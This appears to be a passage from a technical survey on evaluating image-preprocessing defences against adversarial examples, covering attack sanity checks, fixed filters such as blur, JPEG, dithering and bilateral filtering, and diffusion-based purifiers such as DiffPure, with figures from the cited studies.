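A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so accuracy under the best possible attack cannot rise as the budget grows. If measured accuracy rises, the attack is missing perturbations that work. The same is true of extra attack steps, provided that the attacker keeps the best perturbation found so far. Most checks on an evaluation strengthen the attacker in some way and look for accuracy that rises or stays the same.

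Adding PGD steps should lower the model's accuracy until it levels off. If single-step FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD with many steps, PGD has probably got stuck. The step size needs varying as well, since Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to stall after a few iterations. Once it stalls, more steps don't make the attack stronger.

For a random defence, the evaluator should increase the number of EOT samples until the result settles. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, increasing the samples from one to five raised the attack's success rate against DiffPure from 49.0% to 63.6%. Ten samples raised it to 67.4%, but the time per image went from 2.3 to 21.4 minutes because the computation no longer fitted into memory at once. An evaluation that stops at one sample to save computation may overstate robust accuracy by more than fifteen points.

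A large enough perturbation budget must reduce any classifier to guessing. With pixel values between 0 and 1, for example, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey. If a defence still seems to work at that budget, the attack's optimiser has failed to find perturbations that exist. Attack success against DiffPure rises with the budget as expected, from 63.6% at 4/255 to 97.8% at 8/255 and 100% at 16/255.

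Attacks that don't use the defence's gradient should do no better than attacks that do. If they do better, the gradient-based attack is probably too weak to test the defence. This happened in the original evaluation of thermometer encoding, where the adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under a gradient-based attack but only 67% on adversarial images transferred from another network. Random search shouldn't succeed where a gradient-based attack fails either, and Athalye and colleagues suggest checking this by sampling 100,000 or more points within the perturbation budget.

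The results of such transfer tests depend heavily on the source model, so low transfer from one convenient source is weak evidence that a defence works. At 16/255, Wang and colleagues' perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks 6.2% of the time on average. When the source was an adversarially trained vision transformer, plain PGD fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time. Perturbations computed through a mean filter succeeded against DiffPure on 7.4% of images, compared with 63.6% for those computed through the short diffusion purifier.

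## Choosing a fixed image filter: compression, blur, dithering and added noise

Fixed filters, which follow a set formula and contain no trained network, need the least compute of any preprocessing defence. Guo, Rana and colleagues argued early on for several of them in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), and researchers still propose new ones. To choose a filter, an engineer needs to know what it removes from an image and whether an attacker can build a perturbation from what remains.

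### What each filter removes

Gaussian blur weakens fine patterns more than broad ones. With a standard deviation of 3 pixels and a window of 9 by 9 pixels, it leaves 5% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 2 pixels, 10% at 8 pixels, 67% at 16 pixels and 91% at 32 pixels. A perturbation made of fine detail therefore loses most of its strength, but an attacker who knows about the blur can use broad patterns instead.

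A bilateral filter smooths surfaces and keeps edges sharp. It replaces the value I(p) of pixel p with a weighted average of its neighbours q, where

weight of q = G(distance from p to q; σₛ) × G(I(p) − I(q); σᵣ)

and G is a bell curve. The second factor depends on how much the two pixels differ. With σᵣ = 0.1 and pixel values from 0 to 1, a neighbour that differs by 0.03 keeps 96% of its weight, while one that differs by 0.5 has practically none. The filter therefore removes small variations within a surface, including fine texture that a classifier may need.

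Total-variation denoising looks for a simpler image z that stays close to the input x. Guo and colleagues first drop half of the pixels at random and then solve

minimise over z: ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z).

M is 1 for kept pixels and 0 for the others, TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the strength of the smoothing. In a row of ten pixels, a ripple of ±0.03 has a total variation of 9 × 0.06 = 0.54, about as much as a single step of 0.5 from dark to light. Removing the ripple reduces the total variation about as much as removing the step would, but changes the pixels far less, so the filter removes the ripple and keeps the step.

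Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. Three bits give eight levels, about 36/255 apart. If the pixel values lie evenly between the rounding boundaries and an attacker raises all of them by 8/255, 22% of the pixels cross a boundary and jump by 36/255, and the other 78% do not change. The average change is still 8/255, which is why the identity function often works as a stand-in for rounding in BPDA.

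JPEG compression also rounds, but it first describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size set for that pattern. At quality 75, with the usual tables and pixel values from 0 to 255, the brightness step is 8 for the broadest pattern and about 50 for the finest. Changing every pixel by ±8 at random gives each pattern a strength of about 8, which in a smooth block rounds to zero for the finest pattern. An attacker who chooses the signs of the same ±8 changes to match the finest pattern can give it a strength of about 53, which survives rounding.

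### The early case for filters

Guo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that classified 76% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, then filtered the attacked images. Without a filter, the attacks nearly always succeeded. Total-variation denoising brought accuracy back to 30–40%, as did quilting, which rebuilds an image from patches of clean ones. Averaging the predictions for 30 random crops worked best, with 40–60% accuracy. When they retrained the network on filtered images, quilting stopped 80–90% of the attacks. But they had computed these attacks on the original network, so the attacker knew neither the filter nor the retrained model.

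In a harder test, the attacker had access to the retrained network but still not to the filter. JPEG at quality 75 and rounding to 3 bits now gave little protection, while the random methods kept up to about 50% accuracy. Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong filter should be random and have no useful derivative.

That advice describes two obstacles to an attacker's gradient. A few months later, Athalye and colleagues reported that BPDA and EOT overcame both, reducing accuracy to zero. The randomness turned out to be a small obstacle. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated the attack with one random draw per step instead of 30 and steps a hundred times smaller. It still succeeded on 99.0% of images, because many small steps average over the random draws much as EOT does.

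### Dithering with K levels

Error diffusion is a way of rounding that preserves local averages. The best-known version, Floyd–Steinberg dithering, goes through the pixels row by row, rounding each to the nearest of K levels and passing the rounding error to neighbours it has not yet reached: 7/16 to the right, 5/16 to the pixel below, 3/16 to the one below left and 1/16 to the one below right.

Suppose K = 3, so the levels are 0, 0.5 and 1, and an area has the uniform value 0.3. Plain rounding would turn all of it into 0.5. Dithering also sets the first pixel to 0.5, which is 0.2 too bright. It then lowers the next pixel by 7/16 of that error, to 0.2125, which rounds to 0. Over the whole area, about 60% of the pixels become 0.5 and 40% become 0, so the average stays near 0.3.

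In *Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples*, Lo and Patel (2021) tested error diffusion with two levels per colour channel. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked each one through its filter, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Where a filter had no useful derivative, they treated it as the identity in the backward pass.

| Filter | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack through the filter |
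|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 90.2% | 0.2% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 90.1% | 3.0% |
| Rounding to two levels | 78.9% | 15.3% |
| Dithering to two levels | 88.6% | 9.5% |

The attack took only five steps, so a longer one would probably reduce these figures further. Dithering looked much better with adversarial training, reaching 60.0% robust accuracy, compared with 51.2% without a filter. But Lo and Patel expected error diffusion to make BPDA's gradients inaccurate, so the gain may come from a weak attack. Their JPEG result supports this suspicion, because the attack raised the accuracy of the adversarially trained network with JPEG from 25.0% on clean images to 39.0%.

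In May 2026, Belousov and colleagues extended dithering to more levels and to models that the defender does not retrain. For DINOv2, they used photographs of everyday scenes from PASCAL VOC and an attack budget of 3/255. In this table, the attack is SIA, the strongest of their unaware attacks, and the blur has a standard deviation of 3 pixels.

| Levels K | Clean, dithering only | SIA, dithering only | Clean, with blur | SIA, with blur |
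|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.52% | 27.79% | 89.25% | 80.21% |
| 3 | 91.74% | 75.23% | 90.83% | 79.55% |
| 4 | 93.32% | 55.44% | 90.83% | 77.72% |
| 5 | 94.23% | 33.29% | 91.09% | 75.49% |
| 8 | 93.71% | 6.42% | 90.83% | 72.08% |
| 20 | 94.89% | 0.66% | 90.83% | 70.38% |
| No dithering | 94.89% | 0.39% | 90.83% | 69.72% |

When images are dithered to two levels, DINOv2 recognises almost nothing unless a blur then turns the dots back into shades. With 20 levels, the image looks nearly normal and the perturbation passes through. Without blur, three levels work best and lower clean accuracy by only 3.15 points. With blur, the number of levels K matters much less, because the blur alone provides most of the protection.

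Preserving local averages makes a clear difference. Dithering encodes shades as a density of dots, from which blur can recover them, while plain rounding erases them. Rounding to three levels followed by blur reached only 76.41% on clean images and 73.39% under SIA.

Accuracy under weaker attacks that don't take the filter into account is a poor measure of how well the filter works. Mirroring the image left to right removes nothing from a perturbation, yet it raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 31.45%, while JPEG raised it to 52.69%. Under SIA, which designs the perturbation to survive such changes, accuracy was 1.18% with mirroring and 2.75% with JPEG.

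### Other tasks and larger models

Whether dithering improves on plain blur depends on the task. When DINOv2 was used to outline the objects in a scene, adding three-level dithering to the blur raised the overlap with the correct outlines under SIA from 57.5% to 64.6%. For finding photographs of the same Oxford landmark, blur alone did better both on clean images (82.1 against 77.1 in mean average precision, a score for ranking the right photographs first) and under SIA (75.1 against 71.7).

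Belousov and colleagues also tested PaliGemma, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. They attacked its image encoder by altering each image so that its features moved away from those of the original. The table gives accuracy on questions with answers other than a number, yes or no.

| Filter | Clean | Under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 32.7% |
| Blur | 66.9% | 61.5% |
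| Dithering, K = 3, then blur | 66.9% | 61.7% |
| Dithering, K = 3 | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Dithering, K = 4 | 72.1% | 61.0% |

Here, adding dithering to blur helps almost not at all, but dithering works well in place of blur. Dithering to four levels without blur reduced clean accuracy about half as much as blur did and protected almost as well. Blur was particularly harmful on questions that ask for a number, where clean accuracy fell from 72.7% to 56.9%. For a model that has to read small details, an engineer should try dithering alone before adding blur.

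Larger versions of DINOv2 tolerated dithering better. Belousov and colleagues tested three sizes on the landmark task, where SIA reduced the score of every undefended model to below 1.6.

| Parameters | Clean, no filter | Clean, K = 3 | SIA, K = 3 | SIA, K = 3 with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 84.5 | 77.1 | 72.0 | 71.7 |
| 86 million | 88.2 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 83.9 |
| 300 million | 88.9 | 88.6 | 88.9 | 83.2 |

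For the largest model, dithering barely lowers the score on clean images, and adding blur lowers the score under attack. Belousov and colleagues suggest that large models already handle the dithering dots, so blur only removes useful detail. The score of 88.9 under attack is slightly above the filtered model's clean score. SIA therefore did no harm, and this result cannot show how hard the filtered model is to fool. The two larger models were tested only against unaware attacks.

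### Testing the adaptive attack on dithering

Dithering preserves the local averages that blur computes, so using both produces roughly the blurred original plus some grain. A broad perturbation that survives the blur should therefore survive both. In the uniform area with value 0.3, for example, raising every pixel by 3/255 increases the share of pixels set to 0.5 from 60% to about 62%, so the average still rises by 3/255.

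This suggests a simple adaptive attack that uses BPDA with the identity as the stand-in for the dithering and the exact derivative for the blur. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that exact derivatives strengthened their attack on BaRT, a defence that applies many image transformations in random order. On ten ImageNet classes at 16/255, accuracy fell to 25.2% when the attack used exact derivatives wherever they exist, compared with 36.5% when it used the identity for every transformation and 52.3% when it used small networks trained to imitate most of the transformations.

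Belousov and colleagues instead use an adaptive attack that, at some or all steps, quantises the image to a chosen number of levels and passes the gradient back unchanged. In describing the attack, they don't mention differentiating through the blur. Taking the worst result over ten settings, they report that accuracy with three levels and blur fell only from 79.55% to 77.33%, and conclude that the defence is resilient.

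Several of their own figures suggest instead that the attack was weak. Accuracy with blur alone fell by only 2.4 points, from 69.72% to 67.37%. Blur is a linear filter with an exact gradient, and when Lo and Patel attacked through a blur, accuracy fell to 0.2%. They used a larger budget and a smaller network, but the difference is still large.

The attack setting that most resembled the defence was the least effective. When the attacker quantised to three levels at every step, accuracy with three-level dithering and blur was 89.91%. This was less than a point below clean accuracy and ten points above accuracy against an attacker unaware of the defence, even though knowing the defence should not make an attacker less successful.

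Quantising at every step of the attack also raised the undefended model's accuracy from 0.39% to 91.61%. This alone is weak evidence that the attack optimises poorly, because a perturbation made for quantised images need not fool a model given ordinary ones. But the same approach hardly fools the dithered model either. Belousov and colleagues say that constant quantisation restricts the gradients too much, in other words that the attack does not optimise well. They count only the lowest of the ten accuracies, so the failed settings do not inflate the 77.33%. That figure is still an upper bound from a search that left out the blur, and the true robust accuracy may be far lower.

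### Adding noise before a bilateral filter

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (June 2026), Stalder, Grewe and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each image and then smooth it by applying a bilateral filter at least ten times, both in training and in use. They argue that noise and filters stop different attacks.

The argument is about the shape of the adversarial region, meaning all the points within a distance r of an image x that the network misclassifies. An ideal filter φ would leave clean images unchanged and shrink every deviation from them. For a small perturbation a,

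φ(x + a) ≈ x + Ja,

where J is the filter's matrix of derivatives, with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. If the filter halves every deviation, an attacker with a budget of r can only reach points within r/2 of the image. The filter therefore stops an attack if the adversarial region lies near the edge of the budget, but fails if the region comes close to the image.

Noise moves the attacked image in a random direction, which will probably push it out of a thin adversarial region but may leave it inside a thick one. Stalder and colleagues assume that the region has a small, fixed volume. If it extends from the edge of the budget almost to the original image, it must then be thin, and noise defeats it. If it is thick, it must stay near the edge of the budget, where the filter defeats it. To get past both defences, the attacker needs a region that is thick and close to the original image, and the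 fixed volume may be too small for that.

This argument is a reason to try the combination, but it doesn't prove that it works. Real bilateral filters change clean images and do not shrink every deviation. The noise is also much larger than the argument suggests. On CIFAR-10 its standard deviation is 0.18, so before filtering it moves an image by an ℓ2 distance of about 9.9, while an attack at 8/255 can move it by at most 1.74. Nearly every noisy copy therefore lies far outside the region that the argument describes.

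Stalder and colleagues tested the parts separately on EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked it with one of AutoAttack's PGD versions and with PGD plus EOT, using perturbations of about 8/255.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 bilateral filters | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
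| 10 filters, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% |
| Noise, then 10 filters | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Noise, then 50 filters | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| Fast adversarial training | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

Under PGD, adding noise and then applying ten filters raised accuracy by 36.2 points, while the separate gains from noise and filtering sum to 26.1. Stalder and colleagues call this effect supralinear and found it in four of six tests. But EOT cut accuracy almost in half while averaging only two draws per step, and more draws would probably cut it further. Under EOT, even 50 filters did not match a form of adversarial training that takes little compute.

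Going from 10 to 50 filters made the defence much more effective while barely reducing clean accuracy. The extra filters may remove more of the perturbation. They may also make the attacker's gradient less useful, since it has to pass through 50 filters in a row. The results of these attacks don't show how much each explanation contributes.

The supralinear effect of combining the filter with noise did not carry over to larger images. On ten ImageNet classes at about 4/255, accuracy under PGD was 10.9% without a defence, 27.0% with the filter, 38.2% with noise and 37.9% with both. Stalder and colleagues suspect that each part alone achieved most of the possible gain. For photographs of ordinary size, the filter may not be worth adding to noise.

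### What training on noise gives back

A network needs training on noisy images to stay accurate on them, but Gao and colleagues argue that this training reduces the protection the noise gives. They prove this for a simple model in which each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The classifier assigns a class based on the number's sign. The defence adds noise with an average of 1, and retraining moves the classifier's threshold to correct for that average. The table shows the results of their formulas for noise of standard deviation 1 and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5.

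| Classifier | Right without attack | Right under attack | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, after retraining | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Vote over very many noisy copies | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column. By that measure, adding noise helps, retraining reverses part of the gain, and voting reverses the rest. But in this example, noise never increased the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. It only made the classifier get some inputs wrong before any attack, so an attacker had fewer right answers to change.

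Because the model has one dimension and one threshold, it has no thin adversarial regions for noise to disrupt, so it can't be used to refute Stalder and colleagues' argument. But Gao and colleagues also found the trade-off in image networks, where robustness fell as they fine-tuned a network on its own randomly processed images.

### Noise and filtering with adversarial training

Stalder and colleagues' best results come from adversarially trained wide residual networks (WRNs), a family of convolutional networks. The numbers in each network's name are its depth and width. All scores are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the last column adds EOT to AutoAttack.

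| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 87.44% | 58.28% | – |
| WRN-28-4, noise and 50 filters | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10 | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
| WRN-28-10, noise and 80 filters | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12, from earlier work | 93.04% | 71.41% | – |
| WRN-82-12, noise and 100 filters | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
| WRN-94-16, from earlier work | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |

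The largest network with the filter scored 74.32%, which is 0.6 points above the best earlier model, WRN-94-16. Stalder and colleagues trained it with about 35% of the computation. But under EOT, a more suitable test for a random defence, its score drops to 73.00%, below the earlier model. Its clean accuracy is also 3.6 points lower. Nearly all the reported scores are multiples of 0.04%, which suggests a test set of 2,500 images. At that size, a score near 74% has an interval of ±1.7 points, so the order of the two models is uncertain under either attack. RobustBench would not rank the filtered network anyway, because its rules exclude random defences.

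Even the accuracy measured with EOT may be much too high. Sitawarin and colleagues built a defence from random image transformations and tuned it for robustness. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack with EOT left 61.1% accuracy, ordinary PGD with EOT left 33.8% and a stronger attack left 29.9%. On ten ImageNet classes, the same attacks left 85.5%, 70.8% and 6.3%. AutoAttack stops attacking an image as soon as the model makes one mistake. With a randomised model, that mistake may be due to a lucky draw, in which case the perturbation fails on the next draw.

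The stronger attack reduces the randomness in the gradient. It averages the model's raw class scores over several random draws before computing the loss, gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and combines several kinds of momentum. Accuracy levelled off only after more than a thousand steps. When Sitawarin and colleagues added adversarial training to their defence, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 41.3%, but adversarially trained networks without random transformations reached 45–47%. Stalder and colleagues' filter is different and may do better, but they did not test it against this kind of attack.

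They did design their own attack, TABPDA, which leaves out the noise and computes gradients on an image that has passed only through the bilateral filters. They reason that the noise averages to zero, so the filtered image is the average output of the whole defence. That would hold for a linear filter, but the weights of a bilateral filter depend on differences between pixels. With noise of standard deviation 0.18, two neighbours in a uniform area typically differ by about 0.25. At σᵣ = 0.1, a difference of that size cuts the neighbour's weight to 4% of what it would be without noise. The attack therefore optimises against a filter that behaves quite differently from the real one.

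TABPDA also seems fairly weak in general. It left the undefended network for ten ImageNet classes with 16.1% accuracy, while standard PGD left it with 10.9%. So although Stalder and colleagues report a gain of at least 5.5 points for their WRNs under every attack they tried, including TABPDA, this is not strong evidence of robustness against a determined attacker.

Under the other attacks, the filter's advantage grew as the perturbations became larger than those used in training, but it did not grow in this way under TABPDA. Stalder and colleagues concede that the extra advantage probably came from gradient masking by the bilateral filter. They attribute much of the remaining gain to real robustness because it persists under TABPDA. However, TABPDA ignores the noise and takes only ten steps, so it cannot show how much of that gain is real.

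## Rebuilding the image with a generative model

Unlike a fixed filter, which applies the same formula to every input, a purifier rebuilds the image using what a generative model has learned about real images. Ideally, the rebuilt image shows the same object without the perturbation, because the model's training images contained no such perturbations.

### Searching for the nearest generated image

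Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, built a purifier from a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a short list of numbers z into an image. For an input x, their defence looks for

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

and gives G(z*) to the classifier. No formula yields z*, so the defence takes L steps of gradient descent from each of R random starting points. With L = 200 and R = 10, one classifier recognised 98.8% of MNIST digits under FGSM at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, compared with 21.7% without the defence.

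The attacker in that test knew the whole system, but Samangouei and colleagues argued that 200 steps of descent would make the system's gradient hard to use. Their results suggest that this difficulty provided much of the protection. An attacker who knew neither the classifier nor the defence, and computed FGSM on a substitute network, did more damage than the one with full knowledge, lowering accuracy to 91–93%. Shortening the search to 25 steps also lowered accuracy under the full-knowledge attack to 94.7%, as one would expect if a shorter search gives the attacker a better gradient.

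Athalye and colleagues' attack left 55% accuracy because the inexact search altered their adversarial digits. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, later overcame this obstacle by treating the search error as random noise:

maximise over z: average over random directions u of loss(G(z) + σu), with G(z) within the budget around x.

Here u has length one and σ sets the size of the error. The attack therefore looks for a generated digit that fools the classifier even if the search ends slightly away from it. Within the same budget, accuracy fell to 3%, or 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues recommended.

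Jalal and colleagues also found a condition that would make such a projection safe. Suppose that an image and its attacked version are at most ε apart, and that the search finds a generated image within η of each. The two generated images are then at most ε + 2η apart, so the defence works if the classifier gives the same answer for every pair of generated images that close together. The classifier must therefore already be robust on generated images, although projection reduces the number of images where this is required. A poor generator has a large η, which makes the condition harder to meet.

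### Adding noise and taking it away

DiffPure, from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, a network trained to estimate the noise in a noisy image. The defence has three steps:

1. Mix the input x with random noise n of standard deviation 1: xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · n.
2. Run the reverse process, which removes the noise a little at a time.
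3. Classify the result.

The level t sets the amount of noise. At t = 0, αₜ is 1 and the image does not change, while at t = 1 almost nothing but noise remains. Each reverse step uses the network's noise estimate N(xₜ, t):

xₜ₋₁ = [xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − αₜ) · N(xₜ, t)] / √(1 − βₜ) + √βₜ · n′.

Here t counts single steps, βₜ is the small share of noise for step t, and n′ is fresh noise. Both directions are therefore random, so the same photograph comes out slightly different each time.

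Nie and colleagues proved that the forward process, which adds noise, brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart, never increases as the noise level rises. At a high enough level, the two distributions are nearly the same, so a denoiser trained on clean images should treat attacked images the same way as clean ones.

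On CIFAR-10, DiffPure typically sets the noise level at t = 0.1, or 100 of the model's 1,000 steps. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, where a change of 8/255 becomes 0.063. The noise's standard deviation in each pixel is therefore about five times the size of the perturbation. But a perturbation that uses its full budget on all 3,072 values has an ℓ2 length of about 3.3, even after the image loses 5% of its contrast. The noise along the perturbation's direction also has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the attack shifts the image by about ten standard deviations in that direction.

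The noise therefore hides the perturbation from the eye, but a network that responds to that direction may still detect it. Reducing the shift to one standard deviation would require α ≈ 0.08. The image would then keep only 28% of its contrast under noise with a standard deviation of 0.96, so a classifier would get little information from it.

This is why raising t trades clean accuracy for robustness. When Nie and colleagues raised t from 0.075 to 0.1, clean accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.0%, while accuracy under an attack with BPDA and EOT rose from 77.4% to 81.4%. They also proved that the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t. This bound is lowest at t = 0, where the defence does nothing, so it describes the harm done by noise and does not guarantee that the purifier removes any of the perturbation.

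*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) introduces SSNI, which sets t separately for each image based on the size of the diffusion model's score, its estimate of the direction towards more probable images. SSNI produces a wider range of purified images, but it isn't necessarily harder to attack. In transfer tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, it failed far more often than DiffPure.

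### From 71% to 42%

Nie and colleagues measured 70.6% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and AutoAttack with EOT over 20 draws. The best WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained without extra data reached 65.2%. With a larger classifier, DiffPure reached 71.3%.

These results depended on a gradient through about a hundred passes of a large network. Ordinary software stores the intermediate results of every pass, which took too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which keeps only the final image and retraces the path with a numerical solver. The solver would recover the same path if its steps were infinitely small, but with steps of finite size it drifts. Suppose each step reduces a value by a tenth, so that 1 becomes 0.9. Going back, the solver adds a tenth of 0.9 and gets 0.99. After 100 steps in each direction,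 it ends at 0.37 instead of 1. DiffPure's steps are smaller, but they cause the same kind of error, so the attacker gets a gradient for images that the purifier never produced.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, avoided the solver by using a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they computed an ordinary gradient through a shortened purifier and used it to attack the full one. This is BPDA with a much better approximation than the identity. Accuracy under PGD with EOT fell from 74.4% with the adjoint gradient to 46.8% with the surrogate gradient. For GDMP, a variant that steers the denoising towards the input, it fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%. The accuracy of DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.2% under BPDA to zero under an attack with direct gradients.

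Gradient checkpointing makes the approximation unnecessary. The attacker stores the image after each denoising step but discards the network's internal results. Then, starting from the last step, the attacker reruns the network on one stored image at a time, computes that step's derivative and multiplies it into the gradient. The result is exact apart from rounding if the rerun repeats the same steps and random draws. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that this roughly doubles computing time and keeps memory use constant. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, had already used checkpointing with 200 attack steps. All the figures below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

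| Evaluation | Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA | BPDA with EOT | 81.4% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack, 20 draws | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 46.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | AutoAttack's PGD, 100 steps, 20 draws | 42.8% |
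| Du and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 100 steps, 20 draws | 41.8% |

The last three figures are consistent with one another, since each comes from a sample of 510 or 512 images and has an interval of about ±4 points. Doubling the steps or draws changed Li and colleagues' result by less than half a point. This is good evidence that more PGD on the exact gradient would do little better, though a different kind of attack might. On these figures, DiffPure is about twenty points below the adversarially trained network it originally seemed to beat.

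BPDA was the weakest attack. In Du and colleagues' own test, it left 86.1% accuracy, more than twice what the exact gradient left. BPDA was also weaker than the exact gradient against an older purifier, which makes 1,500 small random moves towards images to which a trained network assigns a low "energy", meaning a high probability. Its designers had measured 54.9% accuracy under BPDA with EOT. Du and colleagues trained a version with a smoother activation function, and attacks using exact gradients reduced its accuracy to 6.1%.

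Faulty evaluations can also exaggerate an attack's strength. *DiffAttack* (2023) combines a memory-saving gradient with an extra loss that pushes the intermediate images off course, and reports 46.9% accuracy for DiffPure under this attack. Du and colleagues reran the attack, saved the adversarial images and classified each by its average over 50 fresh purifications, which gave an accuracy of 61.6%. They warn against recording a success the first time an image fools the model, because single purifications are noisy. On the same 60 images, three runs of one attack gave accuracies of 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%.

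A purifier also has to be trained on images like the ones it will clean. Du and colleagues tested diffusion purifiers trained on different collections in front of the same CIFAR-10 classifier, using PGD with 20 draws at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 35.5% for a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 37.9% for one trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but only 7.7% for one trained on pictures of food. Clean accuracy with the food-trained purifier was still 82.8%, so a developer who checked only clean images might not notice the problem.

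### When the attacker knows the random draws

Early experiments showed that DiffPure depends on randomness. When Nie and colleagues tried a version whose reverse process adds no fresh noise, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.8%, but accuracy under AutoAttack with the adjoint gradient fell from 70.6% to 39.9%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, asked how much of the protection comes from removing perturbations and how much from unpredictability. They first attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy was 69.04% when each attack step used one random draw and 55.96% when each step averaged over ten. They then gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would use on each image.

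Liu and colleagues built two purifiers for this test. One adds noise in both directions, like DiffPure, and the other only in the forward direction. The forward-only purifier lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the forward noise. The other kept a good part of its robustness when the attacker knew only the forward noise, and lost most of it only when the attacker knew the noise in both directions. If the forward noise had removed the perturbation, knowing that noise should have helped the attacker little. They conclude that these purifiers mainly keep the attacker from finding the best attack direction, and that they can be weak at removing perturbations.

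One can accept this result and still defend the method. A server can draw fresh random numbers for each request from a secure generator, and Carlini and colleagues count such numbers as a legitimate secret. Liu and colleagues' attacker is realistic only if the generator's seed leaks. It is also much easier to find a perturbation that fools the model on one known draw than one that fools it on most draws. A vote over noisy copies can come with a proof of robustness, although an attacker who knew the noise in any one copy could probably fool the model on that copy. Hidden randomness therefore protects the model to the extent that no single perturbation works on most draws.

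The objection that matters more in practice is that attackers can try again. If a perturbed image fools the model on 10% of purifications, ten submissions give a 65% chance of at least one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that testing with a single purification misses this risk. A login system can limit the risk by blocking an account after a few failures, but a spammer can resend a picture as often as necessary. The defender can also purify each image several times and take a vote among the model's outputs, which requires several times as much computation.

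### DiffBreak

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, measured both situations. They also found errors in earlier checkpointing code. Some programs rounded time values differently in the backward pass, so the network ran at slightly wrong noise levels. Others left out the gradient through the steering term in purifiers such as GDMP. After correcting these errors, they ran AutoAttack's ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 for up to 100 steps, averaging over ten draws, on 256 CIFAR-10 images with the classifier WRN-70-16.

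| Purifier | Right in all ten purifications | Right by majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| GDMP | 7.0% | 16.8% |

The figures in the middle column come from a strict test, which purifies the image ten times at each attack step and stops at the first mistake. Some successful attacks would therefore fail if the attacker submitted the same image again. The majority figure for DiffPure agrees with the roughly 42% that Du and colleagues found by averaging 50 purifications.

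Kassis and colleagues found no clear benefit from attacks designed for diffusion purifiers. Wang, Fu and colleagues had argued that averaging the gradient over all draws misleads the attacker, so they concentrated their attack on the more vulnerable purifications. With corrected gradients, their method reduced DiffPure's majority accuracy to 38.3%, a result only three images different from the plain attack's. Against GDMP, it did worse than plain averaging, leaving majority accuracy at 25.4%.

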